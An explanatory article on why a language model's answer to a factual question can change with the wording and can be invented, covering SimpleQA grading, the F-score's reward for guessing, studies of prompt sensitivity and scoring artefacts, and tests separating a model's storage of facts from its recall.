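# How the wording of a question affects a language model's answer, and why direct answers can be invented

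## What happens when you ask a language model a factual question?

A language model is a computer system that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Large language models run chat assistants such as ChatGPT, which people now use to look up facts, much as they use a search engine. The assistant writes an answer in full sentences instead of listing pages, and that answer can change with the wording of the question. It can also be a fabrication, meaning content that the model invents and presents as fact. Most research papers call this hallucination.

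### One question, two systems

The question "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" has a short, settled answer, Michio Sugeno. It comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with one answer each, published in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). SimpleQA includes a question only if two people independently reached the same answer and found support for it on at least two different websites, so a search engine could find pages with the answer.

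A search engine does most of its work before anyone types a query. Google's guide for website owners describes three stages. Programs download pages from the web, other programs analyse the pages and store the information in an index, and when a query arrives the system searches the index for matching pages and ranks them. The index covers hundreds of billions of pages, according to Google's page for ordinary users. *Rethinking Search* (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes the classic form of search index, the inverted index, which records the terms that each page contains, how often they occur and in what position. This kind of index treats a word as a string of characters without meaning, so engines add synonyms to the query, and newer ones often keep a second index that matches by meaning.

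For the award question, the search engine collects pages that contain terms such as "Rosenblatt" and "2010", scores them and lists the best. One may be an encyclopedia article with a table of winners, where the searcher finds Sugeno's name in the row for 2010. Every result is a page that somebody put on the web, although the engine may well rank a bad one first.

A language model on its own answers using its weights, the numbers in a neural network that determine which output follows from a given input, and has no index or pages to consult. Models have from under a billion to many trillions of weights. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how developers set them. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the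 actual next token more probable. The network picks up facts in the process, because it completes "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is" more accurately if its weights make "Virginia Woolf" more probable. In post-training, developers train the same network further on questions and instructions with good responses, on people's preferences between responses, and on problems that call for reasoning.

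The prompt is the text given to the model, made up of the user's question and any standing instructions. Software splits the prompt into tokens, and the network computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This repeats until the model generates a token that marks the end. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the text starts with "So long and thanks for", and the most likely next tokens are "all", with a probability of 0.44, and "the", with 0.33. If the software draws "all", the probability of "the" coming next is 0.77.

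The model answers a question by the same procedure. When the question is who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is probable because the model was trained on many lists of questions and answers. Once "Charles" is in the text, "Darwin" becomes probable. The award question works the same way, but the web mentions the 2010 Rosenblatt award far less often than Darwin's book. If the weights favour "Michio", the model probably gives the right answer. If they don't, the probability is spread over many names that would suit such a prize, and the model draws one of them anyway. It then adds a surname that fits the first name rather than the award's records.

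*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) reports the probabilities BERT gave to candidates for missing words in factual sentences. BERT is a 2018 model that fills a blank in a sentence instead of extending it. For the place where Adolphe Adam died, it gave Paris about 61 percent and London 3 (converted from the paper's logarithms). For the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, Rome and Florence tied at about 17 percent, with Naples just behind; Florence is correct. For the origin of Hamburg Airport's name, the top candidate was "Hess", at about 0.1 percent, ahead of the correct answer, "Hamburg". The basic procedure always produces a top candidate, even when no candidate is much more probable than the others. That candidate is usually of the right type (all five leading candidates for Conti are Italian cities), and in a finished sentence it looks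 no different from a well-supported one.

Because of the random draw, a model can also give different answers to the same question, even when the wording is identical. Wei and colleagues asked four OpenAI models the same questions a hundred times each and found that the more often an answer recurred, the more often it was right. Any comparison of two wordings has to account for this variation.

Many current models generate thinking, which is text that works on the question, before they answer. The same loop produces the thinking and the final answer, which depends on both the thinking and the prompt. A closed-book answer draws on the weights alone, with no documents consulted. For a web-backed answer, the system first searches the web and adds text from some of the results to the prompt, so Sugeno's name may already be in the text that the model extends. Abstention means declining to answer,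 saying "I don't know" or asking for missing information. In a closed-book setting, the model generates an abstention like any other text. It outputs "I don't know" when training has made those tokens more probable than a name, not because a lookup found nothing.

### Correct, incorrect, not attempted

A model that abstains and a model that gives a false name both fail to answer the question, but only the second misleads anyone. SimpleQA therefore grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues illustrate the grades by asking which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's football World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

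| Grade | Rule | Responses that would earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Contains the whole reference answer and contradicts none of it | Names Weghorst |
| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge | Names Virgil van Dijk; or names Weghorst and adds that van Dijk may have scored too |
| Not attempted | Does not give the whole reference answer, and contradicts none of it | Says it does not know; or tells the user to look online |

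A second language model grades each response by comparing it with the reference answer. It marks a wrong name as incorrect even if the response includes a hedge, meaning a word or phrase such as "I think" or "might" that signals uncertainty.

Newer models have replaced GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but their 2024 scores show why the third grade is useful. GPT-4o got 38.2 percent of the questions right and 60.8 percent wrong, and left 1.0 percent unattempted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9 percent right and 36.1 percent wrong, and left 35.0 percent unattempted. GPT-4o gave more right answers, but it also gave far more wrong ones. The questions were deliberately hard, because Wei and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models had got it wrong. They estimate that about 3 percent of the questions are faulty, for instance because reputable sources disagree.

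Researchers often combine the grades into one number, the F-score. It is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With *N* questions, *A* attempts and *C* correct answers, it equals 2*C*/(*N* + *A*). GPT-4o scored 38.4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 35.0, which hides most of the difference between them. The F-score also rewards guessing. One more guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score, or about 19 percent for GPT-4o. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe an alternative that gives one point for a correct answer, none for an abstention and a penalty for an error. With a penalty of nine points, a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 90 percent likely to be right.

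Papers still use the three grades, but their rules for borderline answers differ. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of the test, keeps the grades and the F-score but proposes changes to the grader's instructions, partly because of disputes over numbers that are approximately right. The instructions in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) count even a random guess as an attempt. *Cortex* (2026) grades incomplete answers as incorrect, whereas the original test grades them as not attempted if they contradict nothing. Because of these differences, abstention rates from different papers are only roughly comparable.

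### Where the comparison with search holds, and where it breaks

A prompt is like a search query in that its wording affects what comes back. According to Google's guide, a search for "bicycle repair shops" will probably bring up local results, while "modern bicycle" is more likely to bring up images. In a language model, every probability depends on the prompt, so different wording gives a different distribution and sometimes a different answer.

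A search result leads to a page with an address, and often an author and a date. The page may be wrong, but the searcher can open it, judge it and compare it with other results. A closed-book answer has no such page behind it. Pretraining combines the contents of an enormous number of documents into one set of weights, and Metzler and colleagues point out that a model learns assertions such as "The sky is blue" without learning which documents contain them. If a user asks for a source, a closed-book model generates the reference too, and may make it up.

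When a language model answers without looking anything up, a wrong answer has the same form as a correct one, so it is harder to notice than a failed search, which tends to return pages that are visibly about something else.

### A short history of the comparison

Researchers compared language models with databases before they compared them with search engines. Petroni and colleagues turned stored facts into sentences with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted how often a model ranked the right word first. The larger version of BERT ranked the right word first for 32.3 percent of about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database. A conventional system that extracted facts from sentences known to state them scored 33.8 percent, with generous help in matching names. BERT did best, at 74.5 percent, on one-to-one relationships, such as that between a country and its capital.

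Petroni and colleagues cautioned that BERT might only have learned which words occur together. They also called their figures a lower bound on what the models know, because some alternative sentences worked better than theirs and others worse. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) summarizes later work on both points, including a study by Poerner and colleagues that attributed the performance to names that are easy to guess, and one by Elazar and colleagues that found inconsistent answers to paraphrases, which ask for exactly the same information in different words. Models can now recall far more. In 2019 the best closed-book score that Petroni and colleagues could cite for GPT-2 on Natural Questions, a standard set of questions, was 4.1 percent. By 2024 Wei and colleagues had rejected the same test as too easy.

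Metzler and colleagues, all at Google, proposed replacing the index with a model trained on the links between words and documents, which would write the answer and cite its evidence. They called the language models of the day "dilettantes" because these could not justify a statement by pointing to a document. For a question about the health benefits and risks of red wine, a search engine returned relevant pages, while a language model returned a coherent answer with no sign of how authoritative it was. Search has not followed their proposal. Google's guide, in a version from August 2025, still describes an index, and assistants that cite web pages generally run a search first, then generate text from the results.

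*Situating Search* (Shah and Bender, 2022) replied to the proposal, objecting to both its goal and its means. It argued that a single synthesised answer hides the range of sources and sounds too final. Its best example is a person in the United States who asks for the number of a 24-hour advice nurse, unaware that the right number depends on the patient's hospital or insurer. A list of results at least shows which organisation each number belongs to. A model might give one number, possibly not a real one, without saying whom it serves. The example still shows what a single answer can leave out, although a capable assistant today could ask which insurer the person has.

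Shah and Bender also claimed that expecting reasoning from a language model is a "category error", because its training only teaches it to predict words. That claim has not held up. Current models reason through arithmetic and much harder problems, and Jurafsky and Martin treat training for reasoning as an ordinary part of post-training. The objection about sources does not depend on the claim about reasoning. Bender (2024) repeated the broader position in lecture slides, quoting from a later paper with Shah that the study of information retrieval is not "a set of tasks to be solved by AI".

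The version best known to general readers is the writer Ted Chiang's *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), which compares a model to a compressed image file that keeps the gist of a picture and discards detail. The essay opens with a Xerox copier that in 2013 copied a floor plan with three rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres and labelled all three 14.13. To save space, the copier had stored one label for three that looked alike. Because the wrong labels were legible rather than blurred, readers could detect the error only by checking the original plan. Chiang argues that a fabricated answer is the same kind of error, a plausible reconstruction of something the compression discarded.

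The analogy explains why a closed-book answer resembles a paraphrase of the web more than a quotation from it. It is now less accurate as an account of what models can do. Chiang supported it with GPT-3's arithmetic, which fell to 10 percent accuracy on five-digit numbers, but later models have overcome that weakness. Chiang also wrote that companies' willingness to train new models on the output of old ones would be a reason for confidence in that output, and that the analogy would no longer apply once the output was as good as the input. Developers now routinely train on model-generated text, but they usually filter it first, which suggests that the raw output is still not as good as the input.

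## How much does rewording a question change the answer?

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's answer changes when someone rewords the prompt without changing its meaning. Researchers first studied it in models that fill in a blank. In 2020 Jiang and colleagues put the same facts to such models in several phrasings, and Elazar and colleagues studied paraphrases a year later. In 2023 Sclar and colleagues changed only the format of the prompt, such as capital letters and spacing. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) reports that this changed scores by up to 76 percentage points. *POSIX* (2024) proposed an index of prompt sensitivity because developers often announced new models without reporting it.

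Most of this work reported average scores, which help someone choose between models. But a person who has asked one question needs to know whether a different wording would have changed the answer.

### Thirteen models and many wordings

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Same Question, Different Answers*, using four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, and nine downloadable Llama and Qwen models with up to 32 billion weights. The questions came from four benchmarks, or standard tests: 1,129 from SimpleQA, 511 from TruthfulQA (which asks about common misconceptions), 989 school maths problems from GSM8K and 152 harder problems from MATH-500.

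A rewrite that changes the question's meaning would make a model look unstable when it isn't, so Faghih and colleagues filtered their rewrites. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote each question several times, following a tip such as "reorder the clauses" or using a tone such as formal or casual. The researchers threw out rewrites that shared 80 percent or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1 mini then judged whether each remaining rewrite asked for the same thing, and a smaller model checked that the original and the rewrite implied each other. Five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs of originals and rewrites, and agreed with the filter on 96.9 percent of the SimpleQA pairs and 92.4 percent of the GSM8K pairs.

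The models answered with deterministic decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so a changed answer reflects the wording rather than random sampling. For the two factual benchmarks, four judge models graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a grade counted only if at least three agreed.

The table defines the measures and gives GPT-4.1's results on SimpleQA. For each question, *k* is the number of wordings and *c* is the number of those wordings that the model answers correctly.

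| Measure | Definition | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | Share of questions with a correct answer to the benchmark's own wording | 38.3% |
| Average accuracy | Mean of *c*/*k* over all questions | 37.4% |
| Majority-vote accuracy | Share of questions whose most frequent grade is "correct" | 38.4% |
| Mismatch rate | Share of questions whose original grade differs from the most frequent grade | 13.9% |
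| Disagreement rate | Share of questions whose wordings earn at least two different grades | 29.7% |
| Any-paraphrase accuracy | Share of questions with *c* ≥ 1 | 49.2% |
| All-paraphrase accuracy | Share of questions with *c* = *k* | 25.0% |

GPT-4.1 answered about half of the questions correctly in at least one wording, but only a quarter in every wording. GPT-4o's range was wider relative to its score. It answered 19.8 percent correctly in the original wording, 31.0 percent in at least one paraphrase and 7.6 percent in all paraphrases.

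### How gains and losses cancel

The original score and the majority-vote score in the table differ by a tenth of a point, yet the grade changed on nearly 14 percent of the questions. At its measured rates, GPT-4.1 would get 38 of 100 questions right in their original wording, get 50 wrong and abstain on 12. Faghih and colleagues report rates at which about 4 of the 38 right answers (11.3 percent) stop being right when the answer is chosen by majority vote across paraphrases, and about 4 of the other 62 (7.2 percent) become right. The score is still 38, although about 8 questions have changed between right and not right. About 5 more switch between a wrong answer and an abstention, which doesn't affect the score but matters a good deal to the person asking.

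Across the study, average accuracy typically moved by less than 5 points from the original wording, and by 7.3 at most. The most extreme case of gains and losses cancelling out was Qwen 3 1.7B on TruthfulQA. It scored 16.9 percent both before and after the vote, though its grade changed on 23.1 percent of the questions.

A low mismatch rate does not make a model reliable, though. GPT-4.1 mini's grade changed on only 6.9 percent of SimpleQA questions, half the rate of GPT-4.1, mostly because it was wrong about 80 percent of the time however the questions were worded. Qwen 2.5 7B had a mismatch rate of 1.8 percent because it abstained on 97 percent of the questions. Some changes in the answer also don't affect the grade. If a model names one wrong prizewinner under one wording and a different wrong prizewinner under another, both answers count as incorrect and the model appears consistent.

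The disagreement rate needs more caution than the mismatch rate, because a single faulty paraphrase can make a whole set disagree but rarely changes a majority vote. Suppose 3.1 percent of the SimpleQA paraphrases are faulty, as the human check suggests, and each question has eight paraphrases (the average on GSM8K was 8.4). If the faults are independent, the chance that a set contains at least one is 1 − 0.969⁸, or about 22 percent. Many faults will not change the grade, but some of GPT-4.1's 29.7 percent disagreement rate probably comes from them.

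On maths, even the mismatch rate depends on the quality of the paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues reran GSM8K using only paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted as equivalent. The mismatch rate fell from 3.1 to 2.0 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7 to 1.4 percent for GPT-4.1 mini, but stayed close to 12.7 percent for GPT-3.5. They conclude that their findings hold under this stricter filter. The overall pattern does hold, but the filter removed a third to a half of the measured instability on these problems for the strongest models.

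Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen 3 with thinking on and off. On average, rewording a question changed the answer less often for larger models and for models that generated thinking before they answered. But on SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts, thinking raised the mismatch rate at four of the six sizes. For the largest model, thinking raised the rate from 15.0 to 20.5 percent on SimpleQA but lowered it from 13.7 to 9.5 percent on TruthfulQA. This is probably because thinking helps a model work out why a popular belief is false, but helps less with recalling an obscure name that the weights make only slightly more likely than the alternatives.

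### Does one right answer reveal knowledge?

GPT-4.1 missed 61.7 percent of the SimpleQA questions in their original wording. For 20.4 percent of those, at least one paraphrase led it to the right answer. Faghih and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has the knowledge but fails to retrieve it. They argue that a lucky guess is very unlikely when a question has so many possible answers. Someone who knew only that the capital of France is a city, for example, would have thousands of candidates.

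But each extra paraphrase gives the model another chance to guess correctly by luck. If each wording independently has a probability *p* of producing a lucky right answer, the probability of at least one in *k* wordings is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With eight wordings, a *p* of 2.8 percent would produce the 20.4 percent. Many factual questions also have fewer plausible answers than "any city in the world". A model that knows roughly when a politician lived can guess the year of an election with far better odds than one in a thousand.

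The formula overstates the role of luck, since a model tends to repeat the same wrong answer across paraphrases. One of the study's weaker models, Qwen 3 1.7B with thinking, offers a rough check. It attempted nearly 80 percent of the SimpleQA questions and got about 1 percent right, so it was guessing almost all the time. Of the questions it had missed, it answered 4.0 percent correctly in at least one paraphrase. GPT-4.1's rate is five times as high, which is hard to attribute to blind luck, but it may reflect better-informed guessing as well as facts the model knows outright.

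The majority vote is a stricter test. Of every 100 questions that GPT-4.1 missed, about 20 got a right answer on at least one paraphrase, but only 7 had "correct" as the most frequent grade. In those 7 cases, the model has probably learned the fact but didn't produce it in response to the original wording (the next section covers how that can happen). This is less certain for the other 13. A user who tried several paraphrases would also see different answers without knowing which to believe, and the model is not much help in choosing. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models can write alternative prompts but cannot predict which of them will work best.

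### When the model paraphrases for itself

If some wordings bring out facts that others don't, a model might do better by considering several at once. Faghih and colleagues tried this on part of SimpleQA by prompting models to write several paraphrases of the question, use them to understand what the user wanted, and then give a single answer. Six of the seven models gave more correct answers, which the researchers report as an improvement. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the share of attempted questions that each model answered correctly.

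| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 18.9% → 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 45.0% → 49.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 44.1% → 45.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 9.3% → 9.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% → 2.0% | 3.7% → 10.8% | 21.3% → 15.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 17.2% → 4.8% |
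| Qwen 3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 5.3% → 5.0% |

The main effect on most of these models was that they stopped abstaining. GPT-3.5 answered 32 more questions in every 100, giving 3 more correct answers and 29 more wrong ones. Its F-score, the combined measure that rewards guessing, still rose slightly, from 12.4 to 13.6, even though anyone relying on the answers would be worse off.

The method worked best on GPT-4.1, which gave 2.4 points more correct answers and almost no more wrong ones. GPT-4o, unlike the other models, became more cautious. It gave fewer correct answers, but its wrong answers fell by more. The method seems to change how readily a model answers at least as much as it improves recall, and the direction of that change depends on the model.

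### A flaw in the models or in the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers mark the answers. Many studies score multiple-choice questions without letting the model write anything. The software simply takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. Other studies extract the answer with a fixed pattern, or count how many words it shares with a reference answer. If the reference answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", word matching gives it only half marks.

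Seven models answered six benchmarks under 12 prompt templates, and a judge model decided whether each answer meant the same as the reference. Switching to the judge made the largest difference for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. When scored by the probability of the options, its accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent depending on the template. The standard deviation fell from 28 points to half a point when the judge scored its written answers instead. The ranking of the models also became much more stable. The judge made little difference on a maths benchmark whose scoring rules already recognised equivalent expressions, which supports the view that the scoring method caused much of the variation.

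The study by Hua and colleagues is strong evidence against the most dramatic early figures, but it contradicts Faghih and colleagues less directly than its title suggests. Faghih and colleagues also used judge models, and the two studies changed different things. On SimpleQA, Hua and colleagues kept the question word for word and varied only the sentence before it, for example by telling the model to "channel your inner detective". Their main measure is also the spread of average accuracy, in which gains on some questions cancel losses on others.

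The two studies nearly agree on how often the verdict on an individual question changes. Hua and colleagues had people grade GPT-4.1 mini's answers to 50 SimpleQA questions under all 12 instructions, and the verdict varied for six of the questions, or 12 percent. Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions themselves and counted abstentions as a separate grade. They found that the same model's grades varied in 18 percent of the paraphrase sets. With a sample of only 50 questions, Hua and colleagues' result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6 to 24 percent, a range that includes 18 percent. Although the figures are similar, Hua and colleagues stress that the verdict is usually stable, while Faghih and colleagues stress that it often isn't.

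The human grading seems less favourable to the artefact view on harder questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemma 2 received the same verdict under all 12 templates for only 52 percent of the questions. People reached these verdicts by comparing answers, without a scoring rule.

Judge models also respond to wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines this by varying the judge's instructions, for instance between "Compare" and "Your task is to compare". To guard against this, both teams kept the judge's instructions fixed while the question or template changed. Hua and colleagues also compared the judge with people, and the two nearly always agreed on SimpleQA.

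Janeiro and colleagues found the same weakness in option scoring with a different method. They trained pairs of models on the same documents, one on the original English and the other on a version that a model had translated into Spanish and back, which changed the wording but kept the content. On ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions, the model trained on the original text scored 72.3 percent and the one trained on the reworded text scored 70.0. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, the gap was 4.4 points. Rewording only the correct option raised the small models' accuracy on ARC-Easy by about 8 points, and rewording only the wrong options lowered it by about 12.

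Their remedy, ParaEval, gives every option several phrasings and scores it by the most probable one. In symbols, the score of option *i* is maxⱼ log *P*(*a*ᵢⱼ | *q*), where *q* is the question and *a*ᵢⱼ is phrasing *j* of that option. With this scoring, the gap on ARC-Easy shrank to 0.1 points, and the model that had trailed on HellaSwag led by 1.3 points. Like any-paraphrase accuracy, ParaEval takes the best of several phrasings, but it does so for the wrong options too, so the extra chances do not automatically favour the right answer.

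Janeiro and colleagues conclude that the gaps were artefacts, assuming that models trained on the same content learn the same facts. That assumption may not be quite true, because translation introduces errors and one phrasing of a fact may be easier to learn than another. The finding also matters more to people who build benchmarks than to people who ask questions, because a chat assistant answers in its own words and isn't penalised for being unfamiliar with the official wording.

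### Synonyms, sentence structure and order

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, separated changes of vocabulary from changes of grammar. To change the vocabulary, they had a Llama model replace words with synonyms. To change the grammar, they used software to analyse each sentence and pick a suitable transformation, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one, which the same model then carried out without changing the vocabulary. They then tested 23 models on three benchmarks.

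On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 points on average and grammatical changes by 1.64. GPT-5 mini, one of the newest models in the study, lost 9.3 points from its score of 80.0 with synonyms and 1.8 with grammatical changes. The gap was much smaller on SQuAD, where the answer is in a passage that the model reads. Synonyms lowered the score there, a measure of word overlap, by 3.38 points and grammatical changes by 2.72. On a set of clinical cases with written answers, synonyms lowered scores by 1.25 points out of 50 and grammatical changes by 0.54.

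Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface vocabulary than on grammar, but their own example gives a reason to discount part of the MMLU result. The question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the correct option is "Hierarchy of needs". The synonym version changed this to "Ladder of necessities" and changed a wrong option, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit". These are names of theories, and a synonym for a name is usually not a name for the same thing, so a psychology student might hesitate too. The rewriting model was told to preserve specialist terms, so this was a mistake, but mistakes like it would lower scores without any fault in the models being tested.

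They also report that larger models' MMLU scores fell more, with a correlation of 0.84 between model size and the drop in score. Part of this is probably a floor effect, because the smallest model started at only 13.3 percent and its score could not fall far.

Replacing an ordinary word such as "crucial" with "imperative" is probably a small risk, and replacing a proper name or technical term with a description is a larger one. The order of the options can also matter when a question offers a choice. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, with each pair in both orders. They also asked separately for the figures being compared, such as each river's length. The models often chose an answer that contradicted their own figures, and they would have been right more often if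 they had followed those figures.

Of the three shortcuts they measured, the strongest was the order in which the question named the two things, ahead of how famous each thing was and how closely its name was associated with words like "longest". Qwen 3 1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model tended to pick. The largest models, at 32 billion weights, relied more on their figures, and all of them did so more when the prompt asked them to reason step by step first.

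### Why equivalent prompts come apart inside a model

A person who hears two paraphrases reduces both to one meaning and answers that. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, argue that language models have no such step. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. Let **h**₀ and **h**₁ be the hidden states for two equivalent prompts at some layer, and let *p* be the probability that the model ends up giving to the right next token. For small differences between the hidden states, calculus gives an approximate limit on how far the two prompts can differ in their effect:

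|log *p*(**h**₁) − log *p*(**h**₀)| ≤ ‖∇log *p*(**h**₀)‖ · ‖**h**₁ − **h**₀‖

The first factor on the right is the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the probability responds to small changes in the hidden state. The second is the distance between the two hidden states. If either factor were close to zero, the two prompts would produce nearly the same probability.

Liu and Chu found that the hidden states of equivalent prompts move further apart as they pass through a language model's layers. Image classifiers do the opposite over most of their layers, so two photographs of a dog end up with similar hidden states. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not fast enough to offset the growing distance, so the limit rose. When Liu and Chu forced the two hidden states to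 be equal at a chosen layer, prompt sensitivity fell, which is the best evidence that the distance helps cause it.

Because the limit is high, nothing guarantees equal answers, but the answers don't have to differ much either. The formula is also an approximation for small distances, and 70 is not obviously small. The comparison with the image classifier is weak too, because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's hidden states to a standard length before measuring, and a distance of 70 is only possible without that scaling. Hidden states in language models usually grow longer from layer to layer, so the distance between two of them can increase even if they point in much the same direction. Liu and Chu also tested only small models, with at most 4 billion weights, and several date from 2019.

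A shift in probability is more likely to change the answer when the model was less sure to begin with. If one name has a probability of 0.31 and its nearest rival 0.29, the natural logarithms of those probabilities differ by only 0.07, and a shift of that size toward the rival changes the answer. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, the difference is 2.9 and the same shift leaves the answer unchanged. This would explain why a model recalls a well-known fact under almost any wording but an obscure one only under some.

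Liu and Chu also compared types of rewording by how far apart they pushed the model's hidden states. Typing errors had the largest effect, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, and replacing a few words with synonyms had the smallest. Changing the order of words in the template had more effect than swapping one word for a synonym, which seems to conflict with the finding by Kostić and colleagues that vocabulary matters more than grammar. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Liu and Chu measured distances inside the model while Kostić and colleagues measured scores, and the synonyms in MMLU replaced many more words, including those in the answer options.

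In most of the models, the template around a question accounted for more of the variation in the next token's score than the question did. Standing instructions may well have a similar influence on whole answers. GPT-4o left 1.0 percent of SimpleQA questions unattempted when Wei and colleagues tested it, and 55.8 percent when Faghih and colleagues did. The prompt that Faghih and colleagues published for their self-paraphrasing experiment includes a sentence instructing the model to say so if it doesn't know the answer. If their main experiment used a similar instruction, that instruction changed GPT-4o's answers more than all of the paraphrasing did.

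### Newer models

The newest models in these factual studies date from 2025. Janeiro and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark, Brittlebench, in which rewording that preserved the meaning lowered the scores of leading models by up to 12 percent, so the problem remained.

The most recent measurement, from October 2026, covers decisions rather than facts. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gave models dilemmas in which they had to choose whether to attend to a living subject or an object first. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 285 of the prompts, and two other models removed any version that changed the meaning or barely changed the wording. On the remaining 262, none of the four models tested showed a statistically reliable shift in how often it put the living subject first. This is an average over prompts, so individual choices could have changed in both directions and cancelled out, as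 GPT-4.1's answers did on SimpleQA.

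## Why can a model store a fact and fail to produce it?

Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. If a model gives the wrong answer to "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?", it may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it and failed to produce it. The second is probably what happened when GPT-4.1 missed a SimpleQA question in its original wording but got most of the paraphrases right. An accuracy score counts both failures as the same error. To tell them apart, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested encoding, the storage of a fact in a model's weights, separately from recall, which means producing an encoded fact in answer to a question.

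### Separate tests for storage and recall

Outsiders can't inspect the weights of commercial models, so Calderon and colleagues used the models' behaviour to test whether they had encoded a fact. They took each fact from a Wikipedia passage that names a subject and later an object. The model receives the passage up to the object and has to continue it. For the Oasis fact, the text would break off after words such as "Oasis played their first gig at", and a model that continues with "the Boardwalk" has presumably stored the fact. Chat models don't always continue a text as expected, so a second test keeps the passage but replaces the unfinished sentence with a question. Both tests are run with thinking turned off, to stop the model working out the answer from other facts.

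To test recall, the researchers removed the passage and asked four short questions. Two are direct questions, which ask for the object (where did Oasis play their first gig?), and two are reverse questions, which ask for the subject (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). Each direction has one wording close to Wikipedia's and one that sounds like an ordinary user. The model answers every question eight times, and the question's grade, *g*(*q*), is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones. The definitions are then:

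- A model encodes a fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for at least one of the two passage tests.
- A model knows a fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for all four questions.

The test set, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts with ten questions each: the two passage tests, the four short questions and a multiple-choice version of each short question. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the facts from the introductions of Wikipedia pages, wrote the questions and discarded any fact whose questions had more than one plausible answer in a web search. Thirteen models from Google and OpenAI answered every question with and without thinking, giving about 4.5 million responses. Each fact falls into one of five knowledge profiles, depending on the results.

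| Profile | What it would mean for the Oasis fact | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | Fails the passage tests and the questions, even with thinking | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Recall failure | Completes the passage but fails the questions, even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Recall with thinking | Completes the passage but needs thinking for the questions | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
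| Direct recall | Completes the passage and answers the questions without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Inference without encoding | Fails the passage tests but answers the questions with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98 percent of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95 percent. Without thinking, they encoded but failed to recall 26 and 34 percent of all the facts, respectively. With thinking, those shares fell to 11 and 12 percent. Increasing a model's size improves storage more than recall. Encoding failures fell from 85 percent in the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion weights, to 23 percent in the largest, with 27 billion, while recall failures rose from 13 to 32 percent.

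Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because a model counts as encoding a fact if it succeeds once out of two times, but as knowing it only if it succeeds four out of four. Without thinking, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9 percent of the facts it encoded, but all four questions for only about 65 percent. If knowing a fact required passing only the direct questions, GPT-5 would have failed to recall about 17 percent of its encoded facts instead of 35 percent.

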